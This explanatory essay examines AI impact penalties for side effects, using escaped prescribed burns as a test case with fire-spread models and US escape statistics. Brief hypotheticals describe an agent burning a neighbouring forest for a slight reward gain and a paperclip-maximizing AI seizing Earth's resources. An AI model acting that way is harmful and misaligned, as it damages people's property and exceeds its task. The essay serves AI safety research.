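# Impact penalties for side effects that spread and grow: tests from escaped prescribed burns

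## Background: impact penalties and prescribed burning

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how much it has changed its surroundings. AI researchers proposed such penalties as a general protection against side effects, which are changes an agent causes that are not part of its task. Their standard example is a broken vase, where the damage is complete as soon as the vase breaks, but a fire can keep growing after the person who lit it has left. Land managers deliberately light thousands of fires a year under written rules and keep records of those that escape. These records make prescribed burning a good test of whether impact penalties can handle harm that spreads.

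Suppose an agent's task is to clear the brush from a plot of land by burning it. Its reward function gives ten points once the plot is bare and does not include the forest next door. The agent therefore gets ten points whether it burns only the plot or the forest as well. If burning both is slightly quicker, because the agent need not cut a firebreak or wait for the wind to drop, it will burn both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others, and that an agent pursuing it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

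The designer could subtract points for burning the forest, but would also need penalties for burning the neighbour's barn, damaging the power line and sending smoke over the road. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption in advance, and they gave two reasons to look for a general remedy. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a remedy that works for one task may work for others. Second, side effects are likely to be bad on average, since they disturb conditions that people may have arranged to suit themselves.

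### The agent and its environment

Research on impact penalties mostly uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one time step. Here, it specifies which plots hold brush, which are burning, which are bare, and where the agent is. At each time step the agent chooses an *action*, such as lighting a plot, spraying water or moving, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state.

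Later rewards count for less, which is called *discounting*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

Impact penalties also need a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The rest of the environment carries on, so a plot that is already alight keeps burning.

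### Task reward minus penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the general form of the penalty as follows. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term, r, is the ordinary task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The action leads to state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the *baseline*, a reference state against which the designer measures change. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference between these two states as a number. The scale factor β sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of deviation.

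Krakovna and colleagues use two small examples to show why a designer might penalize irreversible changes instead of forbidding them. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would by default do something they cannot undo, but the first can avoid it by taking a little more time. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, no matter how much someone wanted one.

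A penalty weighted by β can lead the agent to spare the vase but still break the eggs. Suppose the short path is worth 10 points, the detour 9, and the omelette 10, and breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. With β = 2, walking through the vase yields 10 − 2 = 8, less than the 9 for going around it. Breaking the eggs also yields 8, more than the 0 for making no omelette. Any β between 1 and 10 gives the same result. Below 1 the agent breaks the vase, and above 10 it makes no omelette.

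The brush-clearing agent faces both situations. Its own plot is like the eggs, because it must burn the brush to do the job and cannot turn the ash back into brush. The forest is like the vase. A penalty seems more suitable than a ban on irreversible change, which would stop the agent from lighting anything. However, the formula does not distinguish intended changes from accidental ones. The agent spares the forest only if the value d assigns to losing it is large enough to outweigh the gain from carelessness and reaches the agent in time to affect what it does.

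The formula leaves the baseline and the deviation measure open, and a designer can choose them separately. Three baselines are in common use:

- The *starting state* baseline is the state the environment was in when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had replaced only its last action with a no-op.

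There are two main deviation measures. *Relative reachability* measures how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, averaged over all states. *Attainable utility* measures how much the maximum reward the agent could collect has changed, averaged over a set of reward functions.

### Where the idea came from

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; dated 2015 on its title page) is an early formal treatment of impact penalties. It considers AI much more powerful than an office robot. An AI with the goal of making paperclips might, if it were capable enough, take over the Earth's resources to make more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed giving it the utility function U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R measures impact and μ is a scale factor. R has no upper bound, but they wanted u to have one that the AI could easily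 get close to, so that no gain in paperclips could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. One of their suggestions for measuring the distance from that world was to describe the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty would then depend on how much turning the AI on changed the probability of any particular combination of values.

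Armstrong and Levinstein also considered how effects grow. Every action rearranges some particles, and the differences compound over time, so in a strict physical sense every action eventually has a large impact. They did not want to penalize all such effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the apricots, and Alice wins by that one vote. They thought this large effect should count as low impact because, in so close an election, many other trivial events could have changed the result. They therefore looked at changes that an observer could predict beforehand. The spread of a fire is only partly predictable. Nobody can say which tree an ember will reach, but crews do forecast how a fire would behave if it crossed the control line, and a burn plan has to account for that forecast. The breakfast exemption therefore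 does not obviously cover an escaped fire.

Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in terms of ordinary machine learning, using a fictional cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They called the remedy an "impact regularizer". Their first version penalized distance from the initial state, but they immediately rejected it because the agent would resist changes from any source, including natural ones. They then considered comparing the agent's future with the future under a passive policy, and noted that stopping is not always passive. Someone carrying a heavy box who suddenly stops doing anything will drop it, and someone who lights a fire and then does nothing may let it spread.

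Amodei and colleagues also suggested penalizing an agent's potential to cause harm, even if the agent never acted on it. It might be better, for instance, if a robot never carried a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One candidate measure was empowerment, roughly the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about future states. They pointed out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses would count as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Choosing whether to drop a match in dry grass would also count as one bit.

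Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure. They introduced relative reachability partly to make the penalty reflect the size of a side effect. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to a reference state, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses a different concern. Designers make mistakes in reward functions and correct them later, but a correction doesn't help if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. The paper penalizes changes in attainable utility to keep the agent able to pursue the corrected objective, whatever it turns out to be. It also introduces the stepwise inaction baseline.

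These two groups tested their penalties in small grids containing objects such as a crate, a vase on a conveyor belt or a dish of sushi. An agent can ruin any of these, but the damage does not spread from one object to another. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that there may be bad incentives they had not considered. A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), concluded that many difficulties remained even in defining low impact, let alone building it into a system.

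### Prescribed burns and escapes

A prescribed burn is a fire that people light on purpose to meet a land-management goal. A written plan sets the conditions under which the burn may go ahead, such as ranges of temperature, humidity and wind direction, and these conditions are called the prescription. The US Forest Service lights about 4,500 prescribed burns a year and uses them to reduce fuel on about 1.3 million acres, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024). In a broadcast burn, the crew ignites an area of several acres or more and keeps the fire within a boundary set beforehand. In a pile burn, the crew gathers branches and treetops into heaps and burns them.

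Managers use prescribed burns mainly to reduce fuel. According to GAO, fire suppression, logging and grazing over the past century have changed how often American landscapes burn, and dead trees and undergrowth have built up. Dense stands of small trees let a ground-level fire climb into the canopy, where it spreads fast and becomes hard to stop. A prescribed burn removes grass, needles and twigs but does much less to large trees, so managers often thin a stand with chainsaws first and burn the debris afterwards. They also burn to control insects and disease, get rid of unwanted species and improve habitat. The vegetation grows back, so treatments last about five years in the pine forests of the Southeast and ten or more in the dry conifer forests of the West.

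Recent studies have strengthened the evidence that burning works. A study led by Makoto Kelp, reported by Stanford University (2025), found that prescribed burns cut the severity of later wildfires by 16% on average, and net smoke pollution by 14%. Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke, whose work Stanford University (2026) described, used two decades of satellite data from California and found that the risk of very severe fire drops by 92% immediately after a low-severity fire. This figure is not directly comparable with the 16%, because it covers only very severe fires and applies to low-severity fire in general, not just prescribed burns. Higuera-Mendieta and Burke also estimated that a large burning programme would make smoke worse at first and bring a net reduction as early as the fourth year.

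Leaving the land alone has a downside too. In its national standards for prescribed fire, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG, 2022), which sets common rules for US fire agencies, warns planners not to assume that taking no action is the least risky option. This is somewhat at odds with penalties that measure harm relative to inaction.

An escape, in the plainest case, is a prescribed burn that leaves its planned area and that its managers declare a wildfire. The NWCG standards require a declaration when either of two conditions holds:

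- The fire or the weather has gone outside the prescription, and the crew cannot secure the fire by the end of the next burning period (the part of the day when fires spread most actively).
- The fire has left the project area or is likely to, the backup measures have failed or are likely to fail, and the crew cannot contain the fire by the end of the next burning period.

A patch of flame that crosses the line is therefore not an escape if the crew puts it out within the hour. A fire still inside its boundary can be an escape if it meets the first condition, and managers may also declare a wildfire for other reasons. GAO counts every burn that ends in a declaration. By the Forest Service's figures, that happens in fewer than one in a hundred prescribed burns.

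Calling a prescribed fire "escaped" doesn't indicate how bad the outcome was. *Prescribed fire risk and terminology*, a paper on how fire agencies use these terms, points out that an escaped fire may have destroyed buildings, or may have met all its original goals with little or no harm but needed wildfire crews to put it out.

Both of the NWCG's conditions depend on whether people can still stop the fire by a certain time, not on how many acres have burned. An impact penalty depends on the measured size of a change. For a broken vase, that size is the same today as it will be next week. But an ember that crosses the control line may have burned a square metre when the agent receives its penalty and a valley a week later, without the agent doing anything more. Does a penalty designed for effects of fixed size work when the effect grows by itself?

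## Delayed, spreading and self-amplifying effects, and how fire grows

Side effects fall into four kinds, according to how they develop after the agent has stopped acting:

- A *delayed but fixed* effect comes late and then keeps its size. If an agent nudges a vase off a high shelf, nothing breaks for about half a second. Then the vase hits the floor, and the damage is complete.
- A *spreading but not growing* effect reaches more places while its total stays the same. If someone pours a litre of dye into a river, it may colour ten kilometres of water by the next day, but there is still only one litre of it, and the colour fades as it travels.
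- A *self-amplifying* effect grows faster the larger it already is. In dry fuel, each burning patch heats the patches around it until they burn too, and these heat others in turn.
- A *dormant, then self-amplifying* effect stays small or hidden for a time before it starts to grow. The example here is a holdover fire, which smoulders unseen for days or months and then flares up.

*Models of Wildland Fire and Ember Spread* (Speer, Quaife and Sun, 2026) explains how such a fire comes back. It smoulders below the surface in the duff, the layer of decaying leaves and needles on the forest floor, until it reaches oxygen and bursts into flame as a new fire.

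A designer can deal with the falling vase by waiting a second before measuring the damage, and with the dye by measuring how much went into the river. Neither method works for a fire, because its size at any one moment doesn't determine its final size. A designer also can't classify an action by its kind of effect without knowing the conditions around it, because the same match may burn a handful of leaves and go out on damp ground or burn the valley in dry brush.

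### An invented landscape of 1,000 plots

In an invented example, a landscape consists of 1,000 equal plots of brush, and an agent's spark ignites one of them at step 0. Each burning plot goes out for good after one time step. While it burns, it ignites m other plots on average, where m is the *growth factor*. New fires always start on unburnt plots until none remain.

After n steps the average number of plots burning is mⁿ. The average number that have caught fire so far is the sum of all the generations:

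1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ = (mⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (m − 1)

Suppose first that the brush is damp and m = 0.8. Each generation is a fifth smaller than the one before, so the spark burns an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 plots in total, four of them after the agent has stopped acting. A designer who knew m could penalize the agent for five plots as soon as it lit one, and the penalty would be right on average. A fixed multiplier can correct for the growth in this way whenever m is below 1.

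Now suppose the brush is dry and m = 1.5. At step 3 the average fire has reached only about 8 plots, less than 1% of the landscape. By step 9 it has reached about 113, and by about step 15 it has burned all 1,000. No fixed multiplier works here, because the total depends on how much there is to burn.

These averages hide a lot of variation. Suppose that the number of new fires from each plot follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. With m = 1.5, a burning plot then starts no new fires 22% of the time. Let q be the probability that a fire starting from one plot eventually dies out by itself. It dies out only if every fire it starts also dies out, which gives the equation

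q = e^(1.5(q − 1))

The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.42, so about 42% of these fires go out on their own, after burning fewer than three plots on average, and the other 58% burn the whole landscape. The average of 113 plots at step 9 combines these tiny fires with large ones that have reached about 190 plots. An agent that lights one such fire and sees it go out has therefore learned very little about the danger.

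The chance of a large fire rises sharply around m = 1. With Poisson offspring and plenty of fuel, about 0.14% of fires reach 100 plots when m = 0.8, compared with 8% when m = 1 and 58% when m = 1.5.

### When the crew can no longer stop the fire

Suppose a crew is standing by that can put out c = 4 burning plots per step, before those plots have spread. If x plots are burning, x − 4 are left after the crew's work, and these start 1.5 × (x − 4) new fires. On average the fire stays the same size when

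m(x − c) = x, which gives x = mc / (m − 1)

With m = 1.5 and c = 4, the answer is 12 burning plots. This is the *containment threshold*, the fire size above which the crew on hand can no longer stop the fire from growing. A fire of 10 plots shrinks to 9, then 7.5, then 5.25, and soon goes out. A fire of 14 plots grows to 15, then 16.5, then 18.75. Whether the fire starts above or below the threshold, the gap between them widens by half at every step.

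An unattended fire grows past 12 burning plots between steps 6 and 7. The table gives averages for m = 1.5 and no crew. Solving the same equation for c gives the last column, which is the size of crew that would just hold the fire steady if the crew arrived at that step.

| Step | Plots burning | Plots reached so far | Plots per step a crew must put out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 1.1 |
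| 6 | 11.4 | 32 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 49 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 38.4 | 113 | 12.8 |
| 12 | 129.7 | 387 | 43.2 |

A crew of four that arrives at step 6 slowly brings the fire under control, after it has reached about 87 plots in all. If the same crew arrives at step 7, it only delays the loss of the landscape from about step 15 to about step 17. The fire has still reached less than 5% of the plots when the outcome changes.

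The threshold also depends on the weather. At m = 1.2, a crew of four can hold a fire of up to 24 plots, so a fire of 15 plots is under control. If the wind rises and m goes to 1.5, the same 15-plot fire is too large for the crew. This is one reason the NWCG standards address weather that goes outside the prescription even when the flames are still inside the boundary.

The closest published model is in *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* (Petrovic, Alderson and Carlson, 2012). It divides the land into parcels, and each burning parcel ignites others at one constant rate and burns out at another. A crew adds a fixed amount to the overall rate at which parcels go out, however large the fire is. In simulations, the crew size needed to keep the risk constant grew roughly exponentially with the delay before the crew arrived. Beyond a certain delay, crew size made no difference,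 because by then the fire had usually either gone out or consumed everything. Each 10% rise in the growth rate meant the crew had to reach the fire at roughly a tenth of the size.

Hulsey, Alderson and Carlson (2023) later solved this model exactly in *Birth-death-suppression Markov process and wildfires*. In their notation, β is the rate at which a burning parcel ignites others and γ is the rate at which the crew puts parcels out, both relative to the rate at which a parcel burns out naturally. Growth and suppression balance at γ/(β − 1) burning parcels. With β = 1.5 and γ = 4 that is 8, which matches the invented example, where 8 of the 12 plots at the threshold are still burning after the crew has put out 4.

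Without a crew, a fire that starts in a single parcel dies out with probability 1/β in Hulsey and colleagues' model, or 67% when β = 1.5, compared with 42% in the Poisson example. Their parcels burn for random lengths of time, so more of them go out before igniting anything. The chance of natural extinction therefore depends on the details of how fire passes between parcels, as well as on the average number that each burning parcel ignites. In the same model, if a crew is at work from the first burning parcel, with γ = 4, the chance of the fire dying out rises to over 99%.

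Acting early also helps when people can foresee the danger. *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024) simulates fires through a period of dangerous conditions. Shifting more of the suppression to before that period, without increasing the total, sharply reduced the probability of escape.

### How fast a real fire moves

Fire managers don't normally work with a growth factor. They estimate how fast the front of the fire will advance, and in the United States they mostly use an equation that Richard Rothermel published in 1972. Andrews (2018), in *The Rothermel Surface Fire Spread Model and Associated Developments*, sets out the equation and its later corrections. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

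R = I · ξ · (1 + W + S) / (ρ · ε · Q)

R is the rate of spread, in feet per minute. The top line is the heat that reaches the unburnt fuel ahead of the fire, and the bottom line is the heat needed to ignite that fuel. The terms are as follows:

- I, the reaction intensity, is the heat that each square foot of the front gives off per minute. It depends on how much fuel there is, how fine it is and how tightly it is packed. Moisture and minerals reduce it.
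- ξ (xi) is the share of that heat that warms the neighbouring fuel to ignition on flat ground with no wind.
- W and S are the wind and slope factors. On flat ground S is zero, and a wind that makes W equal to 4 makes the fire spread five times as fast as it would in still air.
- ρ (rho) is the weight of dry fuel in each cubic foot of the fuel bed.
- ε (epsilon) is the proportion of each piece of fuel that has reached ignition temperature when it starts to flame. It is close to 1 for fine grass and much lower for thick sticks, which can catch fire on the outside while the middle is still cool.
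- Q is the heat needed to ignite a pound of fuel. Wet fuel needs more, because the fire must heat and evaporate the water.

Moisture slows the fire in two ways, by lowering I and by raising Q. If a fuel that stops carrying fire at 25% moisture dries from 15% to 5%, Rothermel's formulas give about 25% more heat from the front and about 27% less heat needed for ignition. Together these changes make the fire spread about 70% faster with no change in the wind.

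Rothermel derived the basic form of his fire spread equation from the conservation of energy and fitted the details to wind tunnel experiments and data from Australian grass fires. The equation assumes a steady fire moving through uniform fuel. According to Andrews, it covers only fuel within about six feet of the ground, and does not apply to fire in the crowns of tall trees or to smouldering in the ground. It therefore does not describe the dormant phase of a holdover fire or a surface fire's climb into the canopy.

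The equation does not include the size of the fire, so a large fire and a small one advance at the same speed given the same fuel, slope and weather. Fire can still be self-amplifying, but the amplification is in the area burned rather than the speed of the front.

### From speed to area

Fires in uniform fuel quickly take on the shape of an ellipse stretched downwind. If every part of the edge moves at a constant speed, the fire's length, width and perimeter grow in proportion to time, and its area grows with the square of time. A fire that lengthens by 200 metres and widens by 100 metres every hour covers about 1.6 hectares after one hour and about 57 after six. Its area is then 36 times as large as it was after the first hour, and its perimeter is six times as long.

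The burnt area grows faster as the fire gets larger, because a larger fire has a longer edge from which to spread. This fits the definition of a self-amplifying effect, but the growth is weaker than in the invented example, where the average number of burning plots increases by half at every step. An elliptical fire quadruples in area between the first and second hours but grows by only 21% between the tenth and eleventh.

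Speer and colleagues point out that the area can grow with the cube of time, rather than the square, if the ellipse also becomes more elongated, as it does when the wind keeps rising. From more than 500 fires in the western United States between 2015 and 2021, they also selected the 22 with enough measurements to show a long-term trend. In 15 of these the area grew roughly in proportion to time, and in the other seven roughly with the square of time.

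The 15 linear fires were large and damaging, but over the period measured they added about the same area each day regardless of their size, so strictly speaking their growth was not self-amplifying. The sample of 22 fires is small and selected, and crews usually fight large wildfires, which would slow their growth. Speer and colleagues discuss an analysis by Juang and colleagues, which used 2,352 measurements and found that area grew on average with time to the power 1.85. The results varied so much that anything between linear and quadratic growth was about equally plausible.

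### Embers and connected fuel

Speer and colleagues suspect that embers explain much of the difference between the two groups. The maps of the Goodview fire, which grew linearly, show one regular patch with no separate fires around it. The Haypress fire grew quadratically, and its maps show many isolated fires near the main one and far from it. Comparing maps is not a controlled test, but the mechanism is plausible because each new spot fire can spread from its own edge.

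*Spotting* is the ignition of new fires by embers. The fire has to throw off burning material, the wind has to carry it, and it has to land while still hot enough on fuel dry enough to ignite. Strong updrafts can carry embers tens of miles. Other embers blow along near the ground and help the flaming front move faster. In an Australian study by Storey and colleagues, which Speer and colleagues summarize, fire area was the best predictor of spotting, ahead of weather, terrain and fuel. If this holds elsewhere, larger fires have a second way of speeding up their own growth, which a control line does not necessarily stop.

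Cellular models represent the land as a grid, as the invented example does, but they also track where each plot is. In the simplest version, plots are randomly assigned fuel or left bare, and fire spreads only between neighbouring plots with fuel. When few plots have fuel, every fire soon runs out of connected plots. Above a certain density, the *percolation threshold*, a connected path of fuel runs from one side of the grid to the other. On a large square grid where fire can move in four directions, the threshold is about 59% of plots. Near the threshold, clearing a few more plots can stop a fire that would otherwise cross the landscape.

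This picture helps explain why fuel breaks work, but it is a poor model of a landscape. In a well-known version, vegetation grows back slowly and fires burn it off, which keeps the grid close to the threshold. Petrovic and colleagues object that this implies a much lower density than real burnable land has. The simulated fires are also thin, ragged and full of holes, while real ones are compact, and the simulated sizes don't follow the observed distribution.

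Newer cellular models include fuel, slope and wind, and researchers can compare their output with real fires. *Neural-Parameterized Cellular Automata for Wildfire Spread* (2026) tests a model on six fires. A common score is the area that burned both in the simulation and in reality, divided by the area that burned in either. A perfect match scores 1, and the model's best score across the six fires was 0.74. In another of the fires, 41% of the burnt area was not mapped as vegetation, so a model that relied on the map would have treated that area as unable to burn.

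*Leveraging Cellular Automata for Real-Time Wildfire Spread Modeling in California* (2025) reports on a simulation that predicted 86% of the cells that burned, but only about 60% of the cells it predicted would burn actually did. Its predicted fire was therefore about 40% larger than the real one, and its overlap score would be about 0.55. Overprediction may be the better kind of error for a safety measure, although an agent using such a forecast would also avoid some safe burns.

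### How wrong the forecasts are

Penalizing an agent for a fire's future growth requires a forecast of that growth. In *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, Cruz and Alexander (2013) collected 49 datasets containing 1,278 comparisons of predicted and measured rates of spread. They included only data from outdoor fires, and excluded any data used to build the model being tested. Rothermel's equation featured in 30 of the 49 datasets.

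Cruz and Alexander called a prediction exact if it was within 2.5% of the observed speed, and 35 predictions (3%) were exact. The average error in a data set ranged from 20% to 310%, and in about half of the sets it was between 51% and 75%. They proposed an error of 35% either way as a reasonable standard for research with good input data. Only eight of the 49 sets had an average error that low.

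In 64% of cases the fire moved faster than the model predicted, and in those cases the predicted speed was too low by about half on average. Since area grows with the square of time at a constant speed, a fire that spreads twice as fast as forecast in every direction burns four times the expected area. Errors in the growth factor, m, matter even more. If a planner thinks m is 1.2 and it is really 1.5, the planner expects the invented fire to reach 26 plots by step 9, but it reaches 113.

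One cause of these errors is that fires don't move steadily. Cruz and Alexander cite experimental fires in shrubland whose highest speeds were between 1.8 and 5.9 times their average. Over short periods, the instrument measuring the wind may also miss a gust that reaches the flames. Forecasts are more accurate when they average over 15 to 30 minutes and when forecasters know the local conditions. The smallest average errors, 20% to 30%, came from experimental and prescribed fires where researchers had measured the fuel and weather on site. People planning a prescribed burn can take the same measurements, but they know more about the fuel inside the boundary than about the fuel an escape would burn.

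Models are still improving. *ADfiRe* (2026) describes a new model of how heat moves through a fire, whose predictions came much closer than those of Rothermel's equation to a set of field measurements of speed, intensity, depth of the flaming front and burning time. It would take a much larger comparison, like Cruz and Alexander's, to show whether the model is as accurate for other fuels and when nobody has measured the weather at the site.

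Better physics may also not be enough to predict the largest fires. Carlson, Hawbaker and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a simulation-based wildfire burn probability map for the conterminous US*, compared a national map of simulated burn probabilities with the fires that followed. The map was useful for estimating hazard, but it under-predicted burned area in the Mountain West, especially from extremely large fires. They suggested that the map's inputs did not reflect changes in climate, vegetation and the ways people start fires.

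### A few fires burn most of the land

Wildfire sizes follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very large events are rare but common enough to account for much of the total. Kondur, Migliorini and colleagues (2026), in *PyroStack*, collected records of 6,994 American fires between 2012 and 2024 that each burned more than 1,000 acres, including some prescribed burns. The largest 1% (70 fires) account for 27% of the burned area, and the largest 10% for 72%. Burned area is even more concentrated when small fires are included. Petrovic and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 1% of fires burn between 80% and 96% of the total area.

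A *power law* often describes these sizes well. Petrovic and colleagues use a form in which the probability that a fire reaches at least size F is proportional to 1/√F, so fires at least 100 times larger are only ten times rarer. If this held for all sizes, the average size would be infinite. The available land and fuel limit how large fires can get, but the average then depends mainly on that limit. An estimate of average damage from a few dozen escapes would probably be too low, because the sample would probably contain none of the worst ones.

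The exact form of the distribution is less certain. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) summarizes earlier fits for the United States and Australia whose exponents are broadly consistent with the square-root rule. Its own analysis of fires in Angola favoured a lognormal distribution, which also has a long tail but eventually falls off faster. In *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026), both kinds of curve fitted most of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires well, across four orders of magnitude, but overestimated the chance of extremely large ones. The tail is therefore heavy, but extending a fitted curve beyond the observed sizes can exaggerate it.

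Petrovic and colleagues' model produces the square-root rule exactly when burning parcels ignite new ones as fast as they go out, which corresponds to m = 1. They do not take this as proof that real fires stay at that point, since other mechanisms also produce power laws. In the model, adding a crew of fixed size made large fires less frequent, but the sizes still followed a power law. Lowering the growth rate cut off the tail much more sharply. This favours damp fuel and light wind over a bigger crew as protection against the worst case, because a fixed crew has less effect as the fire grows.

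### Where real fire differs from the invented example

The invented fire grows too fast once it is large, because every burning plot has equal access to unburnt land. In a large real fire, most of the area has already burned and only the edge can spread. The example also assumes that new fires always start on unburnt plots. If the sparks fell at random over all 1,000 plots, burnt ones included, a large fire with m = 1.5 would stop after about 580. The example is most realistic in the early stages of a fire, or when embers are starting many separate fires.

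The containment threshold also depends on this kind of growth. In constant conditions with no spotting, the perimeter of an elliptical fire lengthens at a constant rate. A crew will eventually surround the fire, however large it was when they arrived, but only if they can build control line faster than the perimeter grows. The area burned by the time the line closes grows with the square of the delay, but no particular size makes the fire unstoppable. A size threshold requires another effect, such as more embers crossing the line as the fire grows, or the fire becoming hot enough to create its own wind. Both happen, so crews can lose a fire they could have stopped an hour earlier. The figure of 12 plots applies only to the example, and no formula this simple gives the equivalent for a real burn.

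Real growth factors also change from hour to hour. The Caldor Fire, described by Kondur and colleagues, was first reported on August 14, 2021 and eventually burned 221,835 acres of California. It grew rapidly between August 15 and 17, when the air was drier and the wind stronger. Using an average value of m for such a fire can be badly misleading, as *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R₀ below one* (2021) shows for the mathematically similar case of an epidemic. Suppose that m is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.1 on the other half. The average m is 0.8, so a planner who used only that average would expect the fire to die out, with about 0.1 plots burning after ten steps. But if each day's conditions last for all ten steps, the average number of plots burning across both kinds of day is 1.3 and rising, and nearly all of that comes from the days with m = 1.1.

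## What the records of escaped burns show

The most useful national figures on escapes come from the US Forest Service, which requires a review of every prescribed burn that becomes a wildfire. After two disastrous escapes in New Mexico, the agency examined its whole burning programme and reported that 99.84% of its burns go according to plan (U.S. Forest Service, 2022). It carries out about 4,500 burns a year, so the other 0.16% is about seven escapes.

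GAO found a lower rate of 0.09%, with 43 escapes among around 50,000 Forest Service burns from 2012 through 2021, or just over four a year. The report also quotes the estimate of seven a year, so the two figures may cover different periods. Together they suggest that between one burn in 600 and one in 1,200 escapes.

### What the rate leaves out

Both figures cover only the Forest Service. States, private landowners, tribes and other federal agencies also burn land on purpose, but many of their records are too incomplete to give a rate. Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues (2025) combined several databases in *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* and found 310 escapes between 1991 and 2020, about ten a year. GAO's list has only nine Forest Service escapes in California over the ten years it covers, so most of the state's escapes are probably missing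 from GAO's count.

Li and colleagues also found records of 4,679 prescribed fires in California over the same period. They warn against dividing the 310 escapes by this total, which would give an escape rate of 6.6%, about 40 times the Forest Service's figure. The records usually include private burns that became large wildfires but often omit those that went well. The escapes also include some agricultural fires. The count of escapes is incomplete too, since both state databases lacked an escape at Victorville that appeared in a news archive.

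The count depends on wildfire declarations, so the rate partly reflects managers' decisions. GAO describes one burn that stayed inside its boundary for several weeks. Its smoke worried a nearby community, and managers declared a wildfire so that they could order aircraft to help put it out. But the Forest Service's review found that in many other cases managers declared too late, apparently because they feared the consequences, and the delay slowed the response.

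The national figures also stop in 2021, and the amount of burning has changed since. It fell by almost half in 2025, according to *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (Sommer, 2026). Dividing the 2025 escapes by the usual 4,500 burns will therefore probably give an escape rate that is too low.

### A small median and a large mean

The median escape in GAO's list of 43 burned 68 acres outside the planned boundary. The smallest burned a quarter of an acre and the largest 20,881 acres. The acreages in the list add up to 89,619, a mean of 2,084 per escape, which is about 30 times the median. The 22 smallest escapes together burned about 600 acres, less than 1% of the total, while the ten that exceeded 1,000 acres burned 93%.

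GAO's list does not include the fire that prompted its report. In April 2022 two Forest Service burns escaped in New Mexico and merged into the Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon fire, which covered 341,735 acres, according to Wildfire Today's *County Commissioners urge USFS to conduct EIS on 50,000-acre fuel treatment project*. GAO says it ended the list at 2021 because that was the last year with complete data, so the fire is missing because of its date and not because of litigation over it. The next table adds the merged fire to the list as a single escape. The fire's acreage includes the land that the Forest Service meant to burn, but that area is too small to matter here.

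| | 43 escapes, 2012–2021 | With Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon |
|---|---|---|
| Total acres | 89,619 | 431,354 |
| Mean acres | 2,084 | 9,804 |
| Median acres | 68 | 69 |
| Largest fire's share of the total | 23% | 79% |

The Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon fire raises the mean escape size almost fivefold and the median by one acre. This heavy tail matters if a designer sets the penalty for lighting a burn equal to the average area lost per burn. The 43 other escapes come to 1.8 acres for each of the 50,000 burns. Including fires as large as Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon requires an estimate of how often they happen, and the record contains only one in roughly 54,500 burns (assuming 2022 was a normal year). A standard 95% confidence interval for a single observed event runs from about one in 10,000 burns to one in 2 million, so such fires could add anywhere from 0.2 to 35 acres to the average loss per burn.

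The true figure is probably not near the top of that range, because the period was extended by a year specifically to include the disaster. Even so, a decade of careful records leaves the penalty uncertain by a factor of more than ten. An agent learning from its own experience would have a worse estimate. If every burn carried the same independent risk, then after 1,000 burns the agent would have a 42% chance of never having seen an escape, and an 82% chance of never having seen one above 1,000 acres.

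Pile burns show how a record of small losses can mislead. On GAO's list, the median escape from a pile burn was about 36 acres, compared with 424 for a broadcast burn, and the largest pile-burn escape was 3,158 acres. A planner in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that pile burns were safer. The following year, one pile burn became the Calf Canyon fire. Another caused the Cerro Pelado fire, which burned more than 60 square miles and came within a few miles of Los Alamos, according to AP's *US Forest Service burn started wildfire that nearly reached Los Alamos* (2023). The Cerro Pelado fire was at least 12 times the size of the largest pile-burn escape in the previous ten years.

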